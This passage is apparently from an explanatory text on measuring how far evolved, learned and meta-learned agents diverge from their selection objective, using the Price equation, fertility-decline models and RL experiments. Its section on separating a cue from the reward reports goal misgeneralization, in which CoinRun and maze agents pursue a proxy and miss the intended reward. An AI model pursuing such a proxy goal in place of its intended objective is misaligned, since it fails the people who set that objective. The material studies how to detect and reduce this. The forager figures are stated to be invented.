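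The Price equation only rearranges numbers the researcher already has, and some critics call it trivial for that reason. Nettle accepts that it is a tautology but argues that the rearrangement shows whether selection was behind a change. The equation cannot predict the next generation, because the covariance and transmission may both be different. Twenty generations of a positive selection term among the foragers would not show that selection will keep favouring devoted parents, or that their devotion causes them to have more children.

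### Children and learners

When agents copy adults other than their parents, descent can be traced through the parents or through the adults copied, and the same event can count as selection in one line and transmission in the other. Suppose two foragers again spend 0.8 and 0.4 of their time on offspring and have three children and one child, respectively. This time each child copies one of the two adults exactly. Three copy the adult who spends less time on offspring and so has more time to be seen, and one copies the other. The children's average is (3 × 0.4 + 0.8)/4 = 0.5, which is 0.1 below the adults' average of 0.6.

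| Who counts as a descendant | Selection | Transmission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Learners | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Both rows are correct. The first shows that children copied habits less favourable to reproduction than their parents' habits, and the second shows why those habits spread. Adding the two selection terms, or using the number of children in one term and the number of learners in the other, would give a meaningless result.

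Micheletti (2020), in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness*, distinguishes two processes. In Cultural Selection 1, a copied behaviour spreads because its carriers have more children, and in Cultural Selection 2, because they attract more learners. Micheletti argues that researchers have neglected the first in their models, and that confusing the two makes it harder to connect explanations based on social learning with those based on reproduction. El Mouden, André and colleagues, in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, had already used the Price equation to define cultural fitness and selection separately from genetic fitness and selection.

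Nettle also uses the equation to ask when culture raises genetic fitness. Let g measure how far someone does the things that lead to many children in the current environment, and let w be the number of people they influence. A covariance equals a slope times a variance, so

w̄ × Δḡ = β × Var(g) + E[w × Δg],

where β is the slope of influence on g. If people who do what leads to many children also attract more learners, β is positive and cultural selection spreads their behaviour. If influential people have fewer children because a career takes time away from a family, β is negative and cultural selection lowers genetic fitness. For the two foragers with unequal numbers of learners, β is −2/0.4 = −5 and the variance is 0.04, which gives −0.2, or −0.1 after dividing by the average of two learners.

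Culture can also raise genetic fitness through the transmission term, if people alter what they learn in ways that helped their ancestors reproduce. Nettle argues that any such gain is due to the earlier genetic selection that shaped their minds, and that much of the dispute between researchers who study cultural evolution and evolutionary psychologists is about which of the two terms matters more. Inherited biases can also lower genetic fitness after conditions change, as the foragers' liking for sweetness does once they have the leaf drink.

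### How a small-family norm could spread

In the 1980s Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd proposed an explanation for small families based on a negative β. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) summarises it as a competition between becoming a biological parent and becoming a "cultural parent", someone whose values other people adopt. Most people can have children, but few can become a teacher or the head of a company. If winning such a position takes time and effort that would otherwise go into a family, the people others copy will tend to have small families.

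A simplified version shows what this requires. Suppose each child takes its norm about family size from its parent with probability A and from a teacher with probability 1 − A. People with a rare small-family norm have a fraction s fewer children than others but are a fraction t more likely to become teachers. The norm's share of the population is multiplied each generation by

A × (1 − s) + (1 − A) × (1 + t),

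so it spreads if (1 − A) × t > A × s. If the norm reduces the number of children by 20 per cent and parents have 80 per cent of the influence, its carriers must be more than 80 per cent likelier to become teachers. If parents' influence drops to 40 per cent, an advantage of about 13 per cent is enough. No one has to want fewer children for their own sake. The norm could be a devotion to study or work that happens to leave less time for a family.

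Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006), in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, adapted another of Boyd and Richerson's models, in which teachers slant what they pass on. Parents sometimes teach a high-fertility norm even if they don't hold it, with probability B_P, and non-parents who hold it sometimes teach a low-fertility one, with probability B_N. If p is the share of adults with the high-fertility norm, the share among those they teach is

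p′ = p + A × (1 − p) × B_P − (1 − A) × p × B_N.

Selection then favours people with the high-fertility norm. If both biases are 5 per cent, the share with that norm eventually settles at:

| Reproductive advantage of the high-fertility norm | Parents have 90 per cent of the influence | Parents have 30 per cent of the influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 93 per cent | 39 per cent |
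| 50 per cent | 99 per cent | 93 per cent |

Newson and colleagues conclude that as people spend less time with relatives, even weak biases can cause a shift to small families. Judging by the last row, this holds only if selection is also weak. A family of three is 50 per cent larger than a family of two, and that advantage keeps the high-fertility norm dominant. However, the model may exaggerate selection, because it makes the norm more common among non-parental teachers as well as parents. If having more children increases only a person's influence as a parent, the figure falls from 93 per cent to about 72. Richerson and Boyd argue that people with small families have more influence as teachers, which could account for the rest of the shift.

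The evidence for the biases is also limited. Newson and colleagues asked 379 women to play an older woman advising either her daughter or a friend about having a baby. When the younger woman would have to raise the child alone because her husband was dying, the odds of thinking she should get pregnant were about 0.3 times as high among participants playing her mother as among those playing her friend. When raising a child would be easy, those playing the mother favoured pregnancy more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The role significantly affected only the participants' own opinions, not the advice they wrote, whereas the model depends on what people tell one another.

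In later models, which Colleran reviews, one cultural trait can help another spread. Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman assumed that as average education rises, children learn more from teachers and less from parents. Even a slight tendency for parents to pass on a preference for education then let a small-family norm spread faster than it could through parents alone. Jeremy Kendal and colleagues found that a preference for contraception can spread against strong selection if people learn a lot from their peers and conform only weakly to a high-fertility norm. Elhanan Borenstein and colleagues modeled several connected groups and found that the preference reached less educated groups at a level of education that would have been too low if those groups were isolated.

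Colleran points out that these models mostly assume that high-status people already have fewer children, so they don't explain why this began. They also tend to treat contraception as a sign of wanting a small family, although in sub-Saharan Africa people who use it often have more children than those who don't. For individuals, the models often predict the same behaviour as economic explanations. A couple with two children may be copying successful neighbours, may have worked out that a third child would be expensive, or may be using the neighbours' success to judge the cost.

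### Whether low fertility can last

People who have many children contribute more to the next generation. If children resemble their parents in this respect, large families should eventually return. The Price equation gives the exact condition for this not to happen. When the trait is itself the number of children, the covariance of w with w is its variance, so

w̄ × Δw̄ = Var(w) + E[w × Δw].

Average fertility stays low only if the second term is negative enough to cancel the variance. Suppose half the members of a population have 0.5 children each and the other half have 1.5, counting one parent per child. The average is 1 and the variance is 0.25. Three-quarters of the children come from the larger families, so children have parents with 1.25 children on average. For fertility to stay at 1, children must on average have 0.25 fewer children than their parents did.

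Some of this drop happens automatically, because some families are large by luck and their children don't inherit it. If luck explained all the differences in family size, the selection and transmission terms would cancel without any cultural change. Culture or some other influence has to offset only the part of those differences that children inherit or learn from their parents.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled fertility as a result of the lifestyles people adopt. According to Colleran, people in their first model inherited a preference for high or low fertility from their parents and also picked up low-fertility lifestyles from others. When parents passed on their preferences accurately, high fertility always took over eventually, even though 80 per cent of people started with the low-fertility preference. In their second model, people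 could have several preferences that affected fertility and could differ more from their parents. Low fertility lasted as long as new low-fertility lifestyles kept appearing fast enough. In terms of the Price equation, each new lifestyle keeps the transmission term negative after selection has made the previous one less common.

A population can also shrink without any new lifestyles if enough children leave the high-fertility group. Suppose its members have 1.3 surviving children each, but only 70 per cent of these keep the group's habits and nobody joins from outside. Each member leaves 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 members in the next generation, so the group shrinks. If everyone else has fewer than one child each, the whole population eventually shrinks too, even though children of large families have more children than average. So a correlation between parents' and children's family sizes is not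 enough to show that large families will return.

The strength of that correlation can also change. *Aggregating the Fertility Transition* predicts that as the relation between education and family size changes, mothers and daughters first become less similar in fertility and then more similar. This shift in similarity first speeds up the overall decline in fertility and then slows it. Data from 40 developing countries in the second half of the twentieth century fit the prediction.

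### Partial and mutual ancestry

The original equation requires separate groups of ancestors and descendants, with each descendant linked to one ancestor. Nettle's singers each had five teachers, which is easy to handle when all five count equally. But real influence is often unequal, and it can run both ways. Nettle describes someone who suggests a theory to a colleague, then finds a flaw in the colleague's draft and writes back, after which the colleague changes the theory again. Each has influenced the other, so neither is clearly the ancestor, and there is no simple way to count either one's descendants.

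Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, extends the equation to cases where ancestry is a matter of degree. Each measurement of a trait gets one weight for how far it counts as a source and another for how far it counts as an outcome, and it can be both. A further weight for each pair gives the strength of the influence of one measurement on the other. A source's fitness w is its average influence on the outcomes, scaled so that the average fitness is 1. The result is

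Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[Δz],

where Δz is now the difference between an outcome's actual trait and the value predicted from its weighted sources. The original equation is the special case in which every weight is either on or off. For a child with two genetic parents, each link has a weight of one half.

Suppose the time each child of the two foragers spends on offspring now ends up a quarter of the way from that of the adult it copies to that of its own parent. Parents then have a weight of 0.25 and copied adults have a weight of 0.75. The devoted forager has three children and one learner, so its fitness is 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1.5. The other has one child and three learners, so its fitness is 1 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.75 = 2.5. Scaled to an average of 1, their fitnesses are 0.75 and 1.25, and the covariance with time spent on offspring is −0.05. This accounts for the whole change in average time,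 from 0.60 among the adults to 0.55 among the children. With equal weights, selection through children and selection through learners would cancel exactly.

Borgstede also applies the equation to learning within one life. The sources are an individual's past actions, with recent ones weighted more heavily, and the strength of each link depends on how much reward followed the action. The covariance then measures how far reward has changed the individual's behaviour. For a forager, an experimenter could compare this selection by inner reward with selection by number of children and by number of learners. A habit such as gathering leaves could have a positive covariance with reward and with learners but a negative one with children.

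However, the generalised equation holds for any weights, including wrong ones. If the experimenter had given parents and others equal weight when the true weights were 0.25 and 0.75, the selection term would have been zero and the transmission term −0.05, but the total would still have been correct. Borgstede acknowledges that influence is often hard to measure. In a simulation, the experimenter can estimate it by rerunning the same moment without one of the adults and seeing how much the child's behaviour changes. This is less reliable when influences interact. For example, a child might copy whichever of two similar adults is nearby, so removing either one alone changes nothing.

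Mutual influence is easier to handle if the program records every act of copying and when it happened. Nettle considers a similar approach for songs, treating each performance as an individual whose ancestors are earlier performances, since a later performance cannot influence an earlier one. For foragers, the individuals would be separate preparations of a dish. But this works only if each preparation draws on a few identifiable earlier ones. If a forager blends something from every dish it has ever tasted, each new dish will have hundreds of ancestors, and nearly all dishes will have about the same influence. The selection term will be close to zero almost regardless of what the foragers prefer, and nearly all the change will appear as transmission.

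## Measuring divergence in meta-learned agents

In this kind of meta-learning, a programmer trains a single forager instead of letting a population breed. The forager lives one life on a randomly generated plain, the program adjusts its neural network so that it will tend to do better, and the forager starts again on another plain. The programmer has written down the selection objective, so nobody has to infer it from births and deaths. But several of the earlier measures don't apply, because they count offspring and this forager has none.

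### An objective without births

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, write the outer objective as

J(η) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) × r_T].

η stands for whatever the outer loop adjusts, the r's are the rewards that the task itself pays over a life of T steps, and γ is a discount factor. The total in the brackets is the *return*. The average covers tasks drawn from a fixed distribution and the random policies with which new agents start. In Cook and colleagues' arrangement the frozen weights already contain a policy, so the average covers tasks only.

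The time horizon still matters. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a life consists of hundreds of short episodes, and trying an unknown object can spoil one episode but improve all the later ones. When the researchers trained for return per episode instead of per life, agents did worse in three of the test worlds.

Most measures that compare what agents pursue with what they achieve also work for meta-learned agents, with return in place of offspring. The experimenter can rank behaviours by inner reward and by return, calculate a shortfall, or swap one learned component for another. The ancestral environment is the set of training tasks, which the program can regenerate.

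Selection gradients, heritability and the Price equation need a population. At each update, one set of weights replaces another, so there is one parent with one descendant. The covariance between a trait and the number of descendants is then zero, and the Price equation assigns the whole change to transmission, even though the outer objective drove all of it. Something like selection does happen inside the update. A common training method changes the weights in proportion to

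E[G × s] = Cov(G, s),

where G is the return of one life and s is the change in weights that would make that life's actions more likely. The two sides are equal because s averages zero. Actions from lives with high returns become more common, although no life has descendants.

Some training loops do have lineages. In population-based training, as Bai and colleagues describe it, the program compares two agents, replaces the worse one's weights and settings with copies of the better one's, and adds noise to the copied settings. The number of copies an agent leaves is its realized fitness, so the population measures apply again.

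### A baseline that can be calculated

In simple meta-learning tasks, an experimenter can calculate the best possible result instead of estimating it from controls. A *Bayes-optimal* agent knows how often each task occurs, updates its beliefs correctly after every observation, and always takes the action with the highest expected return given those beliefs. No agent with the same information can do better on average.

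Take two levers, each of which pays 1 with some unknown probability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent has two pulls. After s payouts and f failures, a lever's chance of paying next time is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The first pull therefore has a chance of 1/2. If it pays, the same lever's chance rises to 2/3 and the agent should pull it again. If it fails, the chance drops to 1/3 and the agent should switch to the other lever, which still has a chance of 1/2. The expected total is

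1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) ≈ 1.08.

An agent that pulls at random averages 1.00, so its shortfall is 0.08. An agent that knew the better lever in advance would average 1.33, but no agent could know this, so measuring the random agent against 1.33 would exaggerate its shortfall.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on 14 tasks with episodes of 20 steps. In ten tasks, the network predicted the next observation, such as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and they measured how far its probabilities were from the optimal ones. In the other four, the network chose between two levers, and they compared average rewards because several different policies can be optimal. Across ten training runs per task, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents.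 The runs differed from one another early in training and then converged on the same behaviour.

The lever-puller treated as optimal in these tests used Gittins indices, which score each lever from its own record. These scores are proven optimal for an endless series of discounted pulls, so they may be slightly suboptimal for an episode of 20. For levers that either give a reward or don't, the experimenter can find the exact optimal strategy by working backwards from the last pull, because two levers and at most 20 pulls allow only 10,626 different records.

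Trained networks that perform as well as the optimal agents can still compute their answers differently. Mikulik and colleagues fitted a map between the internal states of the two. The optimal agents could reproduce the trained networks' outputs well, but the networks did not always reproduce the optimal agents' outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads should lead to the same prediction, so the optimal agent ends up in the same state after both, but a network may not. In the lever tasks, even untrained networks had states that mapped closely onto the optimal ones, probably because a large random network gives nearly every history its own state. Any claim about what agents represent therefore needs an untrained network as a control.

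They also tested networks that could see only the last few steps. These networks performed much worse because they couldn't remember enough, and there is no reason to think they pursued anything different.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives two conditions under which a meta-trained network should match the optimal predictor: the network must be able to represent that predictor, and training must fully converge. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) proves that meta-training drives a newer kind of network, the selective state-space model, towards optimal prediction. But *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) points out that when agents see only part of their world, the optimal policy is intractable to calculate for all but the simplest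 tasks. For a forager on a plain, the experimenter would still have to rely on well-trained controls.

### Separating a cue from the reward

Matching the baseline on the training tasks does not show what an agent is pursuing, just as success on the old plain did not show what the foragers were pursuing. The *separation test* trains agents where some cue always accompanies the rewarded outcome, then tests them where the cue and the outcome are separated.

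The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for touching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, but could be anywhere in the test. The agents still avoided the hazards and ran to the end, and generally ignored the coin.

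The raw score makes this easy to miss because it can look like partial success. In a repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent because coins often lie on the way to the end. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher because it died or got stuck less often. Langosco and colleagues made a similar correction by measuring how often agents ran into a coin that was invisible to them.

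An agent that misses the coin may have been trained on ambiguous levels. If touching the coin and reaching the end always happen together, rewarding either one produces identical training runs from the same random seed, so the agent cannot learn from training which was intended. Its shortfall on the training levels is close to zero, and it diverges only if the objective also covers levels it has never seen. In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which is a mistake only if the designer wanted it to follow shape rather than colour.

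Researchers can control for ambiguity by retraining agents with added levels that separate the cue from the reward. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a different paper with a similar title, agents trained with coins throughout the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. These results suggest that the original agents could have learned to pursue the coin, but their training levels didn't require it. In a maze, however, agents kept using the location of a piece of cheese as a cue until its position varied widely in training, so even an imperfect cue can mislead them.

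The agent may instead have lost its competence in the new surroundings. The experimenter should count deaths and stalls separately from levels in which the agent reaches the end without the coin, as Langosco and colleagues did. Testing agents trained with random coin positions on the same levels also helps to check that the levels are solvable.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of a goal or by a fixed set of responses without one. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of goal-seeking both for an agent that reached the goal wherever it was and for one that went to the goal's old location. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and quickly becomes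 impractical in larger worlds.

When a competent agent misses the reward, the experimenter has to find out what it is pursuing instead. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so an experimenter who inferred the agent's goal from those estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

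### Searching for separating levels

An experimenter can only design a separation test for a cue they have thought of. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, offer a way around this. They measure an agent's *regret* on a level,

regret = (highest expected return of any policy on that level) − (the agent's expected return),

which is the fitness shortfall with return in place of offspring.

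They prove that ordinary training can leave a proxy in place if separating levels, where the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour, are rare enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, separating levels make up 1 per cent of training levels, and training stops once the agent's average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other 99 per cent and at most 1 on each separating level, so it loses at most 0.01 on average and meets the stopping condition. This shows that such an agent is possible, not that training will produce one. In CoinRun, 2 per cent of separating levels was enough to make a large difference.

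One remedy is to let a second program choose the training levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning its reward falls furthest short of the best achievable. If a mouse always runs to the corner of a maze where the cheese usually is, the program will soon generate mazes with the cheese elsewhere. If training comes within 0.02 of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's shortfall will be at most 0.02 on any mixture of the available levels. This guarantee assumes a near-ideal training method and rewards that are correct even in unusual levels. In experiments, existing methods of this kind produced more robust agents than training on randomly drawn levels did, but the agents sometimes still pursued a proxy, like the corner, instead of the intended goal.

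Researchers could use the same search for measurement. With outer-loop learning switched off, the second program could search for plains where a finished forager has the largest shortfall, without anyone needing to guess that sweetness is the proxy. Some of those plains would just be too hard for the forager, so the competence controls would still be needed.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, replace a single separation test with 276. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes. Twelve had one goal object, and the other 96 had one and then another. Each agent then faced every pair from a set of 24 objects, 100 times per pair. Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted that an agent would choose A over B with probability

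1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 90 per cent of the rest. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to compare in training, which would be surprising if they had just become confused.

Those preferences depended on the whole training history. Agents still valued features of their first goal after learning to seek the second. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the new one less. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on black crosses would value crosses but care little about black. Reversing the order could change the final preferences considerably. An experimenter therefore needs to know the training history as well as the latest objective to predict what an agent will pursue. The type of cue that agents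 favour also varies between experiments. Shape usually mattered more than colour here, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the yellow gem.

### Learned rewards and learning rules

The outer loop can also train the inner reward, so researchers can inspect what agents learn to increase, as they can with evolved rewards. Zheng and colleagues trained a network to compute a reward from an agent's entire history so far. Every agent starts with a random policy and learns only from this reward, and the outer loop adjusts the network to raise the return from the task.

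In one of their worlds, object A gives a reward of 1 and object C gives −1, and these values swap every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned inner reward began to penalise agents for choosing the better object. This made them less committed to it, so they adapted quickly when the swap came. During those few episodes, the inner and outer rewards favoured opposite choices, so a correlation calculated from those episodes alone would look like divergence, even though the inner reward increased the return over the agent's whole life.

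Zheng and colleagues measured return, compared it in some worlds with that of a hand-designed, near-optimal strategy, and looked at how the inner reward changed over a lifetime. They also gave the reward to agents with reversed controls, extra moves or a different learning algorithm, and it still helped. They did not remove the regularities the reward relied on. A separation test would do so by cancelling the swap. If the inner reward depends on the number of episodes, it will push agents away from the better object for no benefit, and the lost return will measure the divergence.

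*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) lets the outer loop learn the learning rule. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, introduced a method for discovering both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. In the 2025 version, many agents play different games and share one network that determines how they all learn. The outer loop adjusts this network according to the agents' performance. None of the agents leaves copies, so there is no family tree.

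A learning rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked on games not used to discover it, and a version trained on more environments was stronger. The learned rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks. Oh and colleagues found that the agents' predictions reflected upcoming events such as large rewards. These results measure how well agents learn, but don't show which goal they acquire when more than one fits the training. An experimenter could test this by training one group of agents on CoinRun with the learned rule and another with a standard rule, keeping the coin at the end of every level, and then testing both groups with the coin moved. A difference between the groups would show that the learning rule affects which cue agents pursue.

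### Culture passed between trained agents

Cook and colleagues measured success by comparing several generations with one long life. If each generation learns for T steps, their criterion after G generations is

return of generation G > return of one agent that learns alone for G × T steps.

In one task, agents had to work out a hidden sequence of digits. They trained alongside a demonstrator that knew the answer but made mistakes. On new sequences, with only earlier agents to watch, successive generations improved until they outperformed both agents that learned alone and the demonstrators from training. If the demonstrators had been too accurate, the agents relied on them too much and improved less across generations. In a navigation task, performance usually dropped slightly in the last one or two attempts, when agents had little or no chance to watch another agent. That drop is a simple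 measure of how much their success still depended on having another agent to watch.

Cook and colleagues also tried a version in which each generation trained a new network from scratch while watching the previous one. On the digit task, these agents needed one round of accumulation to outperform a single network trained for as long as five generations. The single network had settled too early on a poor solution. Resetting some of its layers also helped, so part of the advantage of culture came from training new networks from scratch.

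The criterion compares two ways of learning, neither of which has to be close to optimal, so it does not measure how far either is from the best possible performance. The solitary control can also be weak. In a route-planning task, agents trained for the longer life made no meaningful progress, so Cook and colleagues used solitary agents trained on shorter lives for the comparison.

Their design also makes a harmful culture unlikely. In the navigation task, the program chose the agent with the highest reward as the model for the next generation, and that reward was also the outer objective. A recipe like the leaf drink would have disappeared after one generation, because its users would have scored badly. In the digit task, agents could see the whole previous generation, but in the version with frozen weights the program still sorted that generation by performance.

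To test whether copying can lead agents away from the outer objective, an experimenter would have to let them choose which demonstrator to copy. During training, the most successful demonstrators could all be blue. In the test, a poor demonstrator would be blue and a good one grey. The experimenter would record which one the agents copied and how much return they lost compared with agents that had nobody to copy.

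## Combining the measures in one experiment

An experimenter finds four populations in which foragers leave 1.2 surviving children on average, and a fifth in which they leave 2.0. The low figures have four different causes, and no single measure can identify all of them. Several measures together can, if the experimenter plans the runs so that the measures can be combined.

### Five populations

In all five worlds there are few foragers, so crowding doesn't limit births.

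- **Settled:** fruit is the only sweet food, and foragers gather it as well as anyone could.
- **Changed:** a plant disease has removed most of the energy from the fruit but left it just as sweet. Foragers still gather it, although they would leave 2.0 children if they dug up roots.
- **Copying:** the fruit is as good as ever, but most foragers have copied the recipe for the leaf drink.
- **Poor reward:** since the first generation, foragers have found bright pebbles more rewarding than fruit, and no mutation has changed this.
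- **Chance:** floods kill many foragers before they breed, whatever they do.

The readings below are deductions from how the measures work. The figures are invented and don't come from any simulation.

| Measure | Settled | Changed | Copying | Poor reward | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children per forager | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fitness shortfall | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Does the most rewarding behaviour leave the most children? | Yes | No | No | No | All behaviours leave the same number |
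| Slope of children on what foragers pursue | Zero, with fewer children on either side | Once positive, now negative | Once positive, now negative | Always negative | Zero on average, but either sign in one generation |
| Children in the ancestral environment | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Children with only the old recipes restored | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Price equation for hours spent gathering fruit | Both terms near zero | Selection negative | Selection positive, transmission more strongly negative | Selection positive, transmission cancels it | Selection keeps changing sign |

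The shortfall is zero in the settled and chance populations and 0.8 in the other three. The slope, averaged over many recent generations, separates the populations into the same two groups. In a single generation, though, the chance population can have a negative slope and look like one of the three with a shortfall. In the ancestral environment, the changed and copying populations recover, while the poor-reward and chance populations stay at 1.2. Restoring only the old recipes distinguishes the copying population from the rest.

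The Price equation also distinguishes the copying population, but only while the drink is spreading. Afterwards, foragers that happen to gather more fruit still have more children, but their children take up the drink like everyone else. The equation's two terms then cancel, so the copying population looks the same as the poor-reward one.

The shortfall and the two tests with restored conditions together separate all five populations. But the settled and chance populations differ in these measures only by the number of children, and a settled population on poorer land could also leave 1.2 children each. To check whether behaviour affects the number of children, the experimenter can make some foragers in each population gather half as much fruit. Those foragers will have fewer children in the settled population and the same number in the chance population.

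Most populations will fit more than one of the table's five categories, like the foragers with both a new recipe and a stronger liking for sweetness. The table is therefore more useful for choosing the next test than for classifying a population.

### Three explanations of small families

Researchers who study human evolution have had a similar disagreement. The anthropologist Eric Alden Smith, in *Three Styles in the Evolutionary Analysis of Human Behavior*, compares three schools and notes that each has its own explanation of why families shrink as societies modernise. Each school's approach resembles one of the measures:

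| School | Explanation of small families | How well does present behaviour serve reproduction? | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary psychology | Minds adapted to past conditions respond badly to new ones | Least well | Ancestral environment test |
| Behavioural ecology | Fewer children keep inherited wealth together, which helps the family line | Best | Comparing behaviour with number of offspring |
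| Dual inheritance theory, which treats genes and culture as two linked systems of inheritance | The people others copy have fewer children | In between | Price equation |

The three explanations match the changed, settled and copying populations. The schools also disagree about what is worth measuring. According to Smith, evolutionary psychologists consider measures of present reproductive success irrelevant and misleading. Behavioural ecologists rely on them, taking a calculated risk by ignoring how a behaviour is inherited and what goes on in the mind.

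Smith argues that the three explanations cannot all be true of the same behaviour but could be true of different ones. A fair comparison would need substantial data from each school on one topic. This is difficult with humans because the schools favour different methods: questionnaires and laboratory experiments, field observation, and mathematical models. In a simulation, an experimenter could apply all three measures to the same population.

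### Six arms

The experiment needs several versions of the world, or arms, that differ in one respect at a time:

| Arm | What happens in it | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes only | Foragers act on inherited rules and never learn | How large a shortfall can be without any inner reward |
| Learning alone | Foragers learn by tasting but cannot copy | What learning changes |
| Wiped copying | Foragers copy, but nothing older than their own generation | What copying changes |
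| Accumulating copying | Foragers copy any recipe, however old | What keeping old recipes changes |
| Direct reward | As in accumulating copying, but the reward is for reproduction | How many children are attainable |
| Random parents | As in accumulating copying, but chance decides whose genome a child gets | What selection on genomes changes |

The experimenter should first evolve about 20 separate populations that learn but don't copy, and save the world each one lives in. Each of the last five arms should then start from every saved world, so that comparisons are between runs with the same ancestors. A single saved world would not be enough, since its genomes might be unusual. The genomes-only arm has to evolve separately from the beginning, because its genomes must contain rules for behaviour instead of rewards.

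Wiping copied recipes is awkward when generations overlap, because no single moment marks the end of a generation. Instead, the experimenter can date every recipe and let foragers copy only those invented since their own birth. A variation on an older recipe must keep the older date, or foragers could still copy old knowledge. This restriction also leaves fewer recipes to copy. To check whether the recipes' age matters and not just their number, the experimenter can run another version of the accumulating arm with a pool limited to the same size.

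Foragers with the direct reward may learn slowly, because a dish's effect on reproduction takes much longer to appear than its taste. Slow learning would make them a weak control, so the experimenter needs several versions of this arm, with different rewards and learning times.

In the random-parents arm, the program can pair newborns so that whenever one member of a pair reproduces, its child gets the other's genome. A forager's behaviour still affects how many children it has, but no longer affects how often its own genome is copied. Swapping genomes this way also keeps family sizes as unequal as before, and unequal families make gene frequencies drift faster. With one parent per child, N foragers whose number of children has a variance of V drift about as fast as a standard population of N/V. For example, 1,000 foragers with a variance of 2 drift about as fast as a standard population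 of 500. Drawing a new parent at random for every birth would make families more equal, so the experimenter would underestimate how much genomes change by chance.

The random-parents arm removes selection on genomes, but selection among recipes continues because foragers still keep whatever tastes sweetest. If the shortfall develops as fast in this arm as in the accumulating arm, genetic change did not cause it.

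Logging how much behaviour varies within each population is also useful. Bolouri and colleagues track this to detect when policies are becoming alike. On the plain, a fall in this variation would be a sign that the slope of number of children on sweetness will soon be impossible to measure.

The size of the world and the agents' senses may also affect the results. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes a study that varied both. Some agents sensed only their own square while others also saw nearby squares, and the worlds ranged from small arenas to ones with tens of thousands of agents. Repeating the arms in a small and a large world would show whether a result depends on the world's size.

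### Dating the onset

To find when divergence begins, the experimenter calculates the shortfall in every generation and fixes a threshold before looking at the results. Treating a single crossing of the threshold as divergence gives many false alarms. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 children, the standard error is 0.1, and there is no true shortfall. Each generation has a 2.3 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, so a run of 200 generations has about a 99 per cent chance of at least one crossing. Requiring three crossings in a row reduces the chance of a false alarm during the run to about 0.2 per cent.

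That calculation assumes errors in successive generations are independent, but they usually won't be, because a good season affects several generations of short-lived foragers. A better check is to apply the same rule to runs in which nothing has changed and count how often it gives a false onset.

A *change-point test* looks for the date that best divides the series into a "before" and an "after". For each possible date k, the experimenter calculates

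SS(k) = Σ (D_t − mean before)² for t ≤ k, plus Σ (D_t − mean after)² for t > k,

where D_t is the shortfall in generation t. The best date is the one with the smallest SS. Take eight generations with shortfalls of 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. Dividing them after the fourth gives an SS of 0.04, and dividing them after the third or fifth gives 0.24. The test will always find some best date, even in pure noise, so the experimenter has to ask how often chance would produce one this good. If the eight values were in random order, the four lowest would come first or last in only 2 of 70 arrangements, or about 3 per cent.

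This version of the test suits a sudden fall, such as one caused by a recipe that spreads in days. For a slow decline, the experimenter should look for a change in the slope of the series. The dates from the test and the threshold should roughly agree. If they are far apart, the series probably has no single clear onset.

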